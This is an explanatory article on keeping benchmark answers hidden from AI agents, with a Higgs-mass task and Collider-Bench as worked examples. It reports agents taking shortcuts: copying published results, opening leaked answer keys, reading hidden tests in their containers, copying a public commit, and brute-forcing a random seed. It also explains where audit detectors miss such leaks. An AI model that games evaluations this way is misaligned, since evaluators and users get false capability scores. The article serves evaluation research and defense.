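# Keeping benchmark answers hidden from AI agents

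## What it means to hide a benchmark's answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track progress. Most early benchmarks for language models were sets of questions, with a program that checked each reply against an answer key. Many newer ones test agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a shell, a code interpreter or web search. An agent can write a program, run it, read the output and try again, so designers can set tasks that would take a scientist days. Often they ask the agent to reproduce a published scientific result from the data.

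The result is already public, so an agent with a search tool can look it up, and a model trained on the paper may not need to search. Either way, the agent can submit the right number without doing the work. Designers try to prevent this by hiding the answer. But "the answer" can mean a file on the designer's computer or a fact about the world, and hiding the file may leave the fact easy to find.

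### A task and its parts

Suppose a designer wants to find out whether an agent can measure the mass of the Higgs boson, the particle that physicists found in 2012 at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The data for this are public. Jomhari, Geiser and Bin Anuar (2017), in *Higgs-to-four-lepton analysis example using 2011-2012 data*, provide a simplified version of the original analysis by CMS, one of the experiments at the collider, and list the collision data behind it. A Higgs boson sometimes decays into two Z bosons, and each Z boson into a pair of leptons (here electrons or muons). The detector measures the energy $E_i$ and momentum $\vec p_i$ of each lepton, and from the four of them the analyst computes

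$$m = \sqrt{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{4} E_i\right)^2 - \left|\sum_{i=1}^{4} \vec p_i\right|^2}$$

in units where the speed of light is 1. If the leptons came from a Higgs boson, $m$ lies close to the Higgs mass. If they came from something else, it can fall anywhere over a wide range. A histogram of many collisions therefore shows a bump on a smoother background, and the position of the bump is the measurement.

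As a benchmark task, this has four parts. The *task specification* is everything the agent receives: a short instruction, the collision data, simulated collisions for comparison, perhaps a paper on the method, a set of tools, and the format of the answer, say one number in GeV (the unit in which physicists state particle masses). The *agent* uses these to produce and submit a number. The *reference answer*, which the designer sets aside, is the value that counts as correct. A natural choice is the world average, which *Gauge and Higgs Bosons* (Takahashi and colleagues, 2026), a summary table of the Particle Data Group, gives as 125.13 ± 0.11 GeV. The *grader*, which can be a short program or another language model, compares the submission with the reference answer. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 111 tasks from 20 astrophysics papers, counts a number as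 correct if it lies within a tolerance that the source paper's authors supplied. For a submission $x$, a reference answer $r$ and a tolerance $\tau$, the agent passes if $|x - r| \le \tau$. In the Higgs task a designer might set $\tau$ to 1 GeV.

Agents' results vary from run to run, so evaluators usually repeat each task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, calls each attempt a trial and the complete record of it, including every message, tool call and tool output, a transcript. The grader in the Higgs task checks only the final number, not the transcript.

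The example is plausible. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), Moreno and colleagues had an agent system reproduce five measurements from archived data from ALEPH, an experiment at CERN's previous collider, and one Higgs measurement from CMS open data. Each analysis began with a short prompt that stated only the goal and the location of the data.

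### Solving, retrieval and recall

An agent can get 125 GeV by *solving* the task, which means selecting the collisions, computing the masses and fitting the bump. Jomhari and colleagues estimate that the full chain on the public data can take a month or more on a single processor. The bump in their simplified version is only about 2 standard deviations above the background, compared with 3.2 in the original publication, so a competent agent could well get a slightly wrong mass or report no convincing signal.

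*Retrieval* means getting the answer during the run from a web page, file, table or figure. This can take seconds. The Higgs mass is in the Particle Data Group's table, and the public CMS website gives that experiment's most precise value, 125.065 GeV. An agent that searches only for the method will probably still find the result, since the introduction to *The Higgs to four lepton analysis from the ATLAS Open Data release*, a programming tutorial, describes a narrow peak "revealing the Higgs at 125 GeV". Cutting the internet connection does not fully prevent retrieval, because the simulated Higgs collisions in the CERN example are in datasets with "M-125" in their names, and the finished plot is stored next to the code.

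*Recall* means producing the answer from what the model learned in training. Any large model can presumably recall the Higgs mass, which is in recent particle physics textbooks.

The grader receives something like 125.1 in each case and awards a pass. More trials do not help. Suppose an agent copies the answer in a fraction $q$ of its trials and is then always right, while in the remaining trials it works honestly and succeeds with probability $a$. Its pass rate is

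$$P = q + (1 - q)\,a .$$

A pass rate alone is not enough to work out how often an agent copies answers and how often its own analyses succeed. A 60% pass rate could equally come from an agent that never copies and succeeds in 60% of its analyses, one that copies half the time and succeeds in 20% of the analyses it attempts, or one that cannot do the analysis and copies in 60% of its trials. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, make the point with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key. They note that language models complicate this further because evaluators cannot inspect what went into the training.

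In the Higgs task, the score even favours copying, because an honest analysis of such a weak bump will sometimes miss through bad luck, while a copied value never will. NIST, the US standards agency, pointed out in November 2025 that loopholes of this kind make comparisons between models unfair, since they penalize models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely.

An agent can also combine these routes to an answer. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) shows a search agent that worked out its own answer to an exam question, then found a copy of the exam with its labels online and submitted the label instead. A combination could also be harder to spot. For example, an agent's fit could give 121 GeV, and the agent could then adjust its selection until the bump moves to 125, a value the model had already memorized. Physicists have long guarded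 against doing this themselves by using blind analysis, in which a team settles its method before it looks at the part of the real data where the signal would be. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for physics agents built on this practice.

What counts as solving a task is open to argument. Jomhari and colleagues offer their example at four levels of difficulty. At one of the easier levels, the user redraws the final plot from ready-made histogram files, which takes between a few minutes and a few hours. An agent that does this has run real analysis code, but someone else selected the collisions. NIST judges such cases by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the prompt contained an explicit rule and whether or not the model should have understood it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*,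 call a similar requirement *task validity*: an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the capability the designer wants to test. The Higgs task with an open internet connection fails this condition, even though its grader makes no mistakes.

### Hiding the file and hiding the value

The obvious precaution is to keep the reference answer and the grader's code away from the agent. Zhu and colleagues include this in their checklist for benchmark designers, but it is easy to get wrong. In KernelBench, a benchmark for code that runs on graphics processors, the correct results remained in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could find them by reading beyond the memory allotted to it.

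If a designer locks away a file containing "125.13", the value is still in the Particle Data Group's table, on the CMS website and in the model's memory. The lock protects against an agent that searches the evaluation machine, but not against one that opens a browser. To hide the value itself, the designer has to make sure that the number appears nowhere the agent can look and that the model did not learn it in training, which is impossible for a textbook constant.

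Descriptions of benchmarks sometimes blur the difference between withholding an answer file and making the answers impossible to find elsewhere. *COLLIDER-BENCH* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) sets ten tasks from four published CMS searches for new particles. The agent simulates the collisions that a hypothetical particle would produce and predicts how many would pass the search's selection criteria. Faroughy and colleagues withhold the reference values and grading code during the run, and they write that separating the public problem from the private scoring target keeps the task from turning into retrieval from plots and tables. Withholding the values cannot prevent retrieval on its own, because the source papers or their auxiliary material contain the same values. Faroughy and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper, so they have a language model inspect the agent's workspace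 and transcript for submissions that do not trace back to a simulation. This audit guards against copying from the literature, while hiding the file serves the more limited purpose of stopping an agent from tuning its output against the grader.

Ye and colleagues go further and remove the target numbers from the manuscripts they give to agents, but the journal's copy of each paper still has them. Making an answer hard to guess doesn't help much either. One ReplicationBench task asks for the number of stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, a six-digit figure that no agent would guess by luck. But the figure comes from a published paper, and Ye and colleagues print it again in their own paper as an example.

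### Why scientific tasks are especially exposed

A designer who makes up a new arithmetic problem can work out the answer and keep it private. But nobody knows the true value of a physical quantity such as the Higgs mass, and the estimates physicists trust are the ones that passed review and were published. A designer who needs a reliable reference answer therefore has to take it from the literature, which is also the first place an agent would look.

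The features that make a paper a good source of benchmark tasks are mostly the same ones that make its answers easy to find. Faroughy and colleagues accept an analysis only if it comes with quantitative reference results, such as published event counts or plots they can read numbers from. Ye and colleagues require peer review, a complete dataset and several numerical findings, which they use as the "ground truth".

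Angulo and colleagues describe the same pattern in clinical genomics, law and cybersecurity, where facts must be on the public record before anyone can build a test on them. They call the result derivative contamination. Even if a designer keeps every question private, the benchmark is "contaminated upon creation" if the questions rest on published case reports that are in the training data.

Barring an agent from all published literature would be a mistake, because real analysis depends on it and a test without it would measure something rather different from the actual work. In *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data* (2026), which describes a physics project and not a benchmark, the agent starts with a local collection of published CMS papers and machine-readable numerical tables. The physicists warn that without such guidance, an agent might select the wrong trigger (the filter that decides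 which collisions the experiment records) or overlook restrictions on the public data.

### Leakage in training and leakage during the run

In training-time leakage, the developer's training data include the answer, so the agent may be able to recall it. In run-time leakage, the agent can retrieve the answer while it works. Han and colleagues use the term *search-time contamination* for a narrower case, in which the search finds material derived from the benchmark itself that reveals the answer, such as a re-uploaded copy of the questions with their labels. A web page with the Higgs mass is not contamination in this sense, since it would exist without the benchmark, but it has the same effect on the score.

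Recall and retrieval mostly need different remedies. If tasks are about findings newer than a model's training data, the model cannot recall the answers, but an agent with a browser can look them up once they are online. Cutting off network access stops retrieval from the web but not recall. Retrieval is also easier to detect, because it normally shows up in the transcript as a search query, an opened page or a file the agent read. Recall leaves no such trace, and if a developer keeps the training data secret, outsiders cannot rule it out.

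Angulo and colleagues conclude that whoever runs an evaluation has to check for run-time leakage every time, because no designer can certify in advance that a benchmark is free of it. Run-time leakage depends on the model, tools and network setting used in a particular run, whereas training-time leakage depends on the benchmark and the training data and stays the same from one run to the next. With published science, both kinds are usually present, and a designer who blocks only one may find the score unchanged.

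### Four views on what to hide

Designers have reached four different conclusions about what to hide. Some let the agent read the literature, as a working scientist would, but forbid copying and audit the run afterwards. Collider-Bench does this, and its auditing model labels copied values as fabricated. Others keep the answer out of the agent's reach by masking papers, cutting network access or both. Novák and colleagues don't rely on published values. They score the agent's analysis on sealed worlds, simulated datasets whose true Higgs mass they choose themselves, so the published value of 125 GeV can be wrong. The fourth view is that evaluators should disclose as much as possible, because outsiders cannot check a score on private data. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing commercial AI systems, concedes that a private corpus is "unfalsifiable by the reader". *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026)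 argues for opening a benchmark's procedures and validity tests to outside challenge, though not necessarily its live questions. Angulo and colleagues favour publishing the procedure that generates the tasks, so that others can make new ones.

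## How answers leak

Hidden answers leaked before language-model agents existed. Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts machine-learning competitions, ran a $10,000 contest to predict how quickly pets on an adoption website would find homes. Kaggle kept the outcomes for the test pets private, but they were still available on the public website. According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the winning team scraped the test data from the site and disguised this with layers of functions that had dull names such as "process". The team used the scraped values for only one pet in ten, because a perfect result would have looked suspicious. Kaggle eventually disqualified the team.

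An AI agent on a scientific task has more places to look. Some exist because scientists publish their work, and others only because somebody built a benchmark, wrote about it or ran it. In the Higgs task they might look like this:

| Where the answer is | What it could be in the Higgs task |
|---|---|
| Text and tables of the source paper | The mass, as stated in the CMS paper |
| Figures | The position of the peak in the published histogram |
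| Supplementary files and data repositories | A downloadable table of the plotted points |
| The authors' code | The finished plot, stored next to the program |
| Reposted copies of the benchmark | A file that lists the task with "125.13" beside it |
| Papers about the benchmark | An appendix that prints the task and its answer |
| The agent's own machine | A solution or grading script in a readable folder |
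| Earlier agents' logs | A public transcript that ends in "125.1" |

A designer can try to clean up the last four, for example by asking a website to take down a copy, but nobody can withdraw the scientific literature.

### The text and tables of the source paper

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 transcripts from 15 agent benchmarks with a method they call HackDetect. For each run, a program flags events such as a search for the source of a question or the reading of a private file. A language model then judges each event. It counts a run as misleading only if there is evidence that the benchmark made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. If an agent opens a held-out file but doesn't use it, the run does not count. As with NIST's standard, the shortcut does not have to break an explicit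 rule.

One of the 15 benchmarks is Frontier Science, OpenAI's set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 made 480 attempts each. Of the 960 attempts, 494 passed, and the audit flagged 331 of those passes (67%). In most of the flagged runs, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. The audit flagged passes at similar rates for the two models (65% and 70%), so the cause is probably the benchmark rather than the habits of one model.

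The 67% is a share of the passes. As a share of all attempts it would be about a third, but nobody audited the failures, some of which may also have involved copying. On 53 hand-labelled runs, HackDetect caught 29 of 38 transcriptions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine derivations, so the true share may well be higher.

Frontier Science accounts for more than three quarters of the flagged transcripts in the audit, as one would expect if published science is unusually exposed. But the comparison is loose because Shao and colleagues selected runs differently across benchmarks. They reviewed only passing runs for Frontier Science. For five of the other benchmarks, they reviewed only runs they had already identified as suspicious, which if anything should have raised the share flagged.

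Limiting an agent to reputable sources does not prevent leaks if the benchmark's questions came from those sources. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave several research agents the first 100 questions of MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. They found no leaks for one commercial agent, Valyu, perhaps because it appears to search curated collections such as PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, rather than the open web. But when they tested Valyu on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, the leakage rate was 78%.

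### Figures

Some papers report a result only as a plot. Judging by the arithmetic, this probably offers very little protection, even though a number is harder to copy from a picture than from a table.

Take a histogram whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 10 events over 500 pixels. A bar that is $h$ pixels high stands for

$$v = 10 \times \frac{h}{500}$$

events, so a bar of 310 pixels reads 6.2. If the agent misjudges the top of the bar by 2 pixels, the error is $10 \times 2/500 = 0.04$ events, or about 0.6% of the value.

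Particle physicists often use a logarithmic axis, on which every factor of ten takes up the same height. Suppose that each factor of ten takes 200 pixels. A bar whose top is $h$ pixels above the mark for $v_0$ then stands for

$$v = v_0 \times 10^{h/200},$$

and a 2-pixel error multiplies the result by $10^{2/200} \approx 1.023$. The reading is off by about 2.3%, whether the bar is tall or short. Short bars are more of a problem on the linear axis, where the error is always 0.04 events. A bar of 10 pixels, worth 0.2 events, could be off by 20%.

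Errors of this size rarely affect a grade. Collider-Bench counts a histogram as accurate if its overall relative error is below 0.33, and a copy within 2.3% in every bin has an error of at most 0.023. When choosing papers for the benchmark, Faroughy and colleagues accept "plots that can be digitized reliably" as a source of reference values. An agent can digitize the same plots, so a published figure is almost as useful to it as a table.

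Documented cases of agents reading answers off figures are hard to find. One reason may be that the same numbers are often in a table, where they are easier to copy. Another may be that auditors could easily miss the behavior. Honest agents open the same figures to understand the analysis, and a value read off a plot does not match the published one to the last digit, so a simple search for exact copies would not catch it.

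### Data repositories and authors' code

Particle physicists deposit the numbers behind their plots in HEPData, the field's standard repository for tabulated results. This is good scientific practice, but it also lets an agent copy the answers. In Collider-Bench, the agent has a command that downloads a named HEPData table, and the file in which it must enter its predictions follows the layout of a HEPData record. The agent may have a legitimate reason to open the record, such as checking how the physicists defined their bins, but it will then also see the published values it isn't allowed to use. Blocking the repository would hide those values but also remove the legitimate information. The benchmark's audit caught agents that turned to published yields after their own simulations had selected no events.

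Authors' code can reveal even more, because an agent can run it to get the answer, and many repositories also contain the output. The best-documented case involves SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents fix or extend real open-source programs and hidden tests check the result. In one task, agents had to add a feature to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, for importing records from another book database. The designers had taken the task from a public commit (a recorded change to a program's code), and the task's identifier contained the commit's identifier.

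The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, downloaded the project's public repository, searched the history for the commit that had added the import, and copied the finished files instead of writing the feature itself. Shao and colleagues recommend that designers remove clues to the public original or block access to the sites that host it. Removing the clues is harder in science, because a task that asks an agent to reproduce a particular analysis usually has to name the paper, and the name is enough to find any code the authors released.

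### Reposted copies of the benchmark

Benchmark designers commonly publish their questions and answers for others to use, and users then copy them to other sites. The largest host is Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models. Han and colleagues tested search agents on three well-known question sets and found that for about 3% of the questions, the agents directly found a Hugging Face dataset containing the correct answers.

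That count covers one website. Wang and colleagues examined exam-preparation sites, forums and question banks, and sorted search-time contamination into three grades. They tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent whose full search history is open to inspection, on six medical benchmarks. The table gives the share of questions affected on three of them. The shares overlap because an agent can encounter more than one grade of contamination on the same question.

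| Grade | What the agent's search turns up | MedMCQA | MedQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A link that points to the benchmark, for example by its name or a question's identifier | 74% | 32% | 41% |
| Question context | The question's exact wording or its source passage, without the answer | 14% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Explicit answer | The question together with the correct answer | 24% | 3% | 1% |

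MedMCQA and MedQA are older collections of exam questions, and people have had years to repost them. MedXpertQA is newer, but publications and hosting sites have already exposed a few of its answers.

The high shares for metadata are the weakest evidence in the table. A program assigns this grade by matching the addresses of search results against a list of patterns, which includes general sites such as GitHub and Quizlet. A result can match even if the agent never opened the page. For question context, the program divides the length of the longest stretch of text that a page shares with the question by the question's length. A language model checks for explicit answers, and this check seems fairly reliable. On one benchmark that people also labelled by hand, it found 83% of the explicit leaks and raised no false alarms.

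Milder leaks, such as finding a question's text, often come before serious ones, such as finding its answer. Wang and colleagues could estimate this link with a statistical model on five benchmarks. On four of them, an agent that had come across a question's text was between 2.5 and 6.7 times as likely to come across the answer at any later step. Finding the question may not be what leads the agent to the answer, since the text and the answer are both more likely to turn up when a question has been widely copied.

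The grades suit exam questions better than published science. An article that a question was written from counts as question context, on the assumption that the agent still has to work out the answer from it. But if the task is to reproduce a published measurement, the article states the answer, so there is little difference between the middle grade and the highest one.

How much an agent finds also depends on its search engine. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google, visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. Another agent, Step Deep Research, did so for 9. Wang and colleagues suggest that its search tools may favour Chinese sites and so miss English copies. The 3% figure in the table comes from a different method and the full set of questions, so it is not strictly comparable, but the method is unlikely to explain such a large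 spread. Because of differences like these, Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to check for leakage every time.

### How an audit finds these leaks

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of what agents do with leaked answers. It introduces a search agent and also audits five others. The questions are of the kind found in BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. To detect leaks, a program first flags every search query or page request aimed at a benchmark, for example because the address contains "browsecomp" or "huggingface". A language model then checks whether the returned content closely matches the question the agent was working on. A run counts as a leak only if both checks are positive.

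The detected leak rate ranged from 2.1% of runs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 11.2% for Agents-A1. The first detection step flags runs that match a set of patterns, and the second removes false alarms, such as an agent that visits Hugging Face for an unrelated reason. An answer on an obscure forum would probably match none of the patterns, so the rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

Pang and colleagues print excerpts from the transcripts, and in many of these leaks the agent acted deliberately. In one run, the agent remarked that a search result was a dataset entry and might contain the answer. It opened the entry, found the answer in fields with names such as "gold_answer", and stated that this settled the matter. In another, the agent guessed which benchmark its question came from, reasoned that the benchmark might include the correct answers, and set out to find its question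 in the raw data file, which had the answer next to the question.

A third agent found a public complaint on GitHub that one of BrowseComp's answers was misspelled. The complaint gave the correct spelling, which the agent repeated in its reasoning. The grader still marked the agent's final answer wrong, and it is unclear from the transcript why.

An agent can also find a leaked answer that it no longer needs. One agent suspected that its question came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording and found a record with the answer, but it had already worked out the same answer from independent sources. An audit can establish that an agent searched for the answer key, but finding out whether the key changed the result usually requires running the task again without the leak.

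Developers have the same difficulty with their own models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document that describes the model and its test results, Anthropic corrected two BrowseComp scores after improving its detection software. The new software found 3 unintended solutions in a single-agent run that the old software had missed, and it flagged 11 in a run with several agents. Anthropic added the leaking sources to its blocklist and reran those 11 problems, and the agents still solved 8 of them. Each correction lowered the score by about a quarter of a percentage point. A blocklist can still miss leaks because it only covers sources that somebody has already noticed.

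### Papers and logs that print the answers

Papers about benchmarks often include a few example questions, with answers to make them easier to follow. These papers are public, and search engines index them. In one run that Pang and colleagues describe, a search result showed part of a conference paper with the words "Ground Truth Answer" followed by the answer to the agent's question. The agent opened the paper and asked its reading tool to extract the ground truth answer. In another run, the agent found a case study that gave the correct answer and described how an earlier system had got it wrong at first and right on the second attempt.

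Benchmark designers can leak their own answers, as Ye and colleagues did when they printed a ReplicationBench answer in their paper. Even people who study leaks can easily make this mistake. Pang and colleagues document these leaks in an appendix that reproduces several BrowseComp answers in full, so agents can now find them there too.

Answers also leak through transcripts of earlier agents' work, which researchers often publish in full so that others can check their results. One agent opened evaluation logs on Hugging Face and found a previous agent's answer to the same question, marked as correct. Another found a file on GitHub recording a different model's entire search. Such a file reveals more than an answer key does, because it also contains the queries, evidence and reasoning. An agent that copies from it can present a convincing derivation along with the right answer, and an auditor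 who reads only the final report would have little reason to doubt either.

Developers can also train models on anything that an agent can retrieve from the web. Pang and colleagues tested how much models already knew by asking them BrowseComp questions without giving them access to the web or any files. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% correctly, compared with an average of 1.5% for a group of smaller open-weight models. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's broad knowledge, but leaked questions in the training data could have the same effect, and this kind of test cannot separate the two causes. Either way, a model that can guess the answer may use its search tools only to confirm it.

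A task description can also prompt the model to recall a published answer. Shao and colleagues describe a task about sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of a given length in order. The description mentioned a publicly documented optimum with 60 comparisons. The agent wrote out the published network and received full marks. The transcript shows no sign that it searched for a network of its own.

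### Leaks on the agent's own machine

An agent doesn't need the internet to find an answer that is already on its machine. Agents usually work in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. In another SWE-bench Pro task, the agent had to fix the way Ansible, a tool for managing computers, handles remote connections. The agent could read both the official fix and the hidden tests that would decide its score, because they were in the container.

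The agent found a copy of the repository in a temporary folder, extracted the hidden tests and ran them. It then compared every source file that the repair changes with the official version, confirmed that they were identical byte for byte, and submitted the patch. As Shao and colleagues put it, the task had collapsed from producing a correct fix to copying a known one. They recommend running hidden tests in a separate environment that the agent cannot read. It is hard to say how common such mistakes are. The audit flagged 14 of 130 SWE-bench Pro transcripts for some kind of shortcut, but it looked only at runs that already seemed suspicious.

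Hidden data can leak even when no file contains it. If the grader returns a score after every submission, an agent may be able to work out the target by trial and error. An agent can also regenerate simulated data if it knows the program that produced it and the seed, the starting number that determines the program's sequence of random numbers.

Shao and colleagues describe a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs and has to learn which is best. The evaluation program took its random seed from a visible setting. One agent tried about 200,000 seeds until it found one that reproduced the first observation to within $10^{-12}$. It could then predict the payoffs, and it picked the best option in every round. Its code never opened a private file, so a check for forbidden file access would not have caught it.

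This was a deliberate test of the benchmark's weak points, so it provides little evidence of how often agents would try this unprompted. Still, designers who simulate their own data to avoid the literature, as Novák and colleagues do, have to protect the seed as carefully as the answer and draw it from a range too large to search.

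## Leaving the sources open and forbidding copying

A physicist reproducing a published analysis starts with the paper and then looks up whatever it leaves out, such as the detector's efficiency or a definition from an earlier paper. Some benchmark designers conclude that a realistic test has to let an agent do the same. They withhold only the scoring values and the grader, tell the agent not to copy the result, and check afterwards how it got its numbers.

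This approach has advantages besides realism. Many tasks can't be posed without the paper, because it defines the measurement. Reading the paper often doesn't settle the answer. Faroughy and colleagues, who released Collider-Bench in May 2026, point out that published analyses leave out details needed for a faithful reproduction, so an agent has to fill the gaps with its own judgment. The approach is also easy to extend. Their first ten tasks come from four papers, and they estimate that at least ten times as many are available. Scientists check each other's work in much the same way. They can't stop a colleague from inventing a number, so they ask to see the records behind it.

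### Recasting a published search

The four papers behind Collider-Bench report searches for new particles. Physicists choose a category of collisions that a hypothetical particle would produce often and known physics would produce only rarely. They count the collisions in that category and compare the count with the prediction from known physics. An excess could be a discovery. If there is no excess, physicists can still rule out theories that predict many more collisions than the detector recorded.

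A paper can test only a few theories against its data. Physicists who want to test a different one use a method called recasting. They write their own version of the analysis from the published description, simulate the collisions their theory predicts, and count how many would have passed the selection. They usually have neither the experiment's full detector simulation nor its internal code, so they rely on faster public software that approximates them.

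Before researchers can trust a recast analysis, they have to run it on a theory that the original paper covered and check that they get the published count. Collider-Bench tests this validation step, which Faroughy and colleagues consider the hardest part of recasting. Validation needs a known number to compare with, so a benchmark that tests it will almost always have public answers.

### The task and the template

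Faroughy and colleagues write a task as $(\mathcal{P}, s, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{T})$, which stands for the paper, the hypothetical signal, the quantity to plot, the histogram bins and the tools. In their sample task, the paper is a CMS search for collisions with photons. The signal is a pair of gluinos, hypothetical partners of the particles that bind quarks together, each with a mass of 1750 GeV. The quantity to plot, in four bins, is the sum of the photons' momenta across the beam and the missing momentum, an imbalance caused by invisible particles.

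The agent gets a template file that lists the bins, with "null" in place of each count. It has to replace every null with the number of signal events it expects in the real CMS dataset, and hand in its code, its simulation files and a short report on its choices. It has 2.5 hours and 128 processor cores. Whatever the template contains when the run ends is the submission.

To fill bin $k$, the agent simulates $N_{\text{gen}}$ signal collisions, applies the paper's selection and counts the $N_k$ that land in the bin. Its prediction is then roughly

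$$\hat{y}_k \simeq \mathcal{L}\,\sigma\,\beta\,\frac{N_k}{N_{\text{gen}}}.$$

The integrated luminosity $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much data CMS recorded, and the cross section $\sigma$ measures how often the process happens. Their product is the number of signal events in the data before any selection. The branching fraction $\beta$ is the share of those events in which the particles decay in the relevant way. If the three factors multiply to 100 events, and 300 of 10,000 simulated collisions land in the bin, the agent should enter 3.

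An agent that misreads the selection puts counts in the wrong bins, which gives the histogram the wrong shape. If it uses the wrong cross section, every count is too high or too low by the same factor, though the shape can still be correct.

### The metric and its tolerance

The grader measures how far the predicted counts are from the reference counts $r_k$ with the relative $L^2$ distance,

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k (\hat{y}_k - r_k)^2}{\sum_k r_k^2}}.$$

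A perfect prediction has $d = 0$, and there is no upper limit. Predicting zero in every bin gives $d = 1$, and so does predicting exactly double the reference count in every bin. Bins with many events dominate, because the formula squares the errors before adding them. Suppose the reference counts are 0.5, 0.5 and 4. An agent that submits 1, 1 and 3.5 has doubled both small bins, but its distance is only 0.21. If it instead submits 0.5, 0.5 and 2.4, both small bins are right, but the distance is 0.39.

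A run passes if $d$ is below 0.33, which was the worst result on any task in a baseline where a physicist supervised Claude Opus 4.7 through the same tasks. Faroughy and colleagues call the criterion deliberately lenient. CMS is more precise. In *Search for supersymmetry in events with at least one photon* (CMS Collaboration, 2017), the source of four of the ten tasks, the experimental uncertainty on the largest expected signal counts is about 8%.

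The baseline also had an advantage over the agents, because its supervised procedure included comparing the final counts with the reference values. The physicist then judged whether a discrepancy came from the approximate detector simulation or from a mistake in the code. An agent under test is not allowed to make this comparison, so it can get the overall rate wrong by a factor of ten without seeing any number that would reveal the error. Some of the gap between the agents and the baseline may therefore come from the ban rather than from the agents' weaker judgment. The ban also makes the test less realistic than its defenders suggest, since real recasters use this comparison to validate their work.

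### How the agents did

Faroughy and colleagues ran six agents three times on each task and reported each agent's average distance per task. The table summarizes those averages. A median of 0.46 means that the agent's average distance was below 0.46 on half the tasks and above it on the other half.

| Agent | Tasks with average error below 0.33 | Median over tasks | Worst task | Average cost per task |
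|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0.46 | 0.79 | $10.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 10 | 0.51 | 11.3 | $14.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 0.76 | 1.46 | $7.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.90 | 1.72 | $3.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0 of 10 | 0.99 | 157 | $0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 8 | 80 | 1,117 | $1.09 |
| Physicist with Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 of 10 (at or below 0.33) | not given | 0.33 | not given |

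These models are from spring 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones. At the time, no agent reliably matched the supervised baseline. The time limit was probably not the main obstacle for the two best agents, whose runs took 34 and 40 minutes on average, but it did affect some runs. In one, Opus 4.7 found and fixed an error in its simulation, which had treated an invisible particle as visible, but the new simulation did not finish in time and the agent submitted the faulty counts.

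The agents were much better at the shape of the histogram than at its overall size. Opus 4.7's worst result is an extreme example. Its average error was 11.3, but rescaling each histogram to the same total reduced it to 0.04. The agent had sorted the events into the right bins but multiplied by a badly wrong rate, so its counts were on average about 12 times too high. Faroughy and colleagues found several causes of such errors, including cross sections for the wrong process or the wrong particle mass. The wording of the task may have contributed, since one line of the sample prompt asks for "relative" bin contents although the task requires absolute counts.

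A single published total would be almost as useful as the full answer to an agent with this weakness, because the agent could rescale its own histogram to match.

### Where the values still are

During a run, the agent's workspace contains the source paper and a tool that extracts the paper's text and figures. The agent has to read the paper to learn the selection. The reference values, the grading code, the other tasks and the files from earlier runs are not in the workspace.

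At least one of the four papers probably contains the answers. *Search for supersymmetry in events with at least one photon* has a table of the expected number of signal events in each search bin for two hypothetical signals. Four Collider-Bench tasks use the same two signals, the same two ranges of total event activity and the same plotted quantity. Faroughy and colleagues don't give the particle masses for these tasks, but the table covers only one choice of masses for each signal, so it very likely contains the reference values or something close to them.

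An agent that reads this paper from start to finish will see the table. To obey the ban, it has to ignore numbers already in its context. People can do this only imperfectly, which is why physicists use blind analysis, and there is little reason to assume that a language model does it better.

CMS also provides some of these numbers in machine-readable form. The CMS web page for the same search links to a HEPData record and offers a data file for a plot of signal counts after each step of the selection. The plot's last six bins are the counts in the search regions. The caption names a signal without gluinos but gives a gluino mass, so the plot presumably shows the gluino signal in the paper's table. If so, an agent could get the answers to two tasks from one file.

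The sample task comes from a different paper, *Search for gauge-mediated supersymmetry in events with at least one photon* (CMS Collaboration, 2017), which also supplies a second task. One of its figures shows the sample task's exact signal, with the same masses, in four bins of the same quantity. CMS stacked the signal on top of the expected background, so an agent copying from the figure would have to read the height of the whole bar and subtract the background, which the paper gives in a table. The subtraction increases the relative error. If the signal is a tenth of the bar, a 2% error in the bar's height becomes a 20% error in the signal, which would still pass a tolerance of 0.33.

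The supplementary material for this search includes a cutflow, a list of how many signal events remain after each selection step. Recasters routinely use cutflows to find mistakes in their code. It is unclear whether an agent in Collider-Bench may do the same. The prompt forbids it to extract bin values "from the paper's figures, tables, HEPData record, or elsewhere", while the benchmark's rules allow it to consult public records for "validation information". A cutflow is validation information, and its totals are not bin values. But an agent that rescales its histogram until the totals match has taken the hardest part of the answer from CMS.

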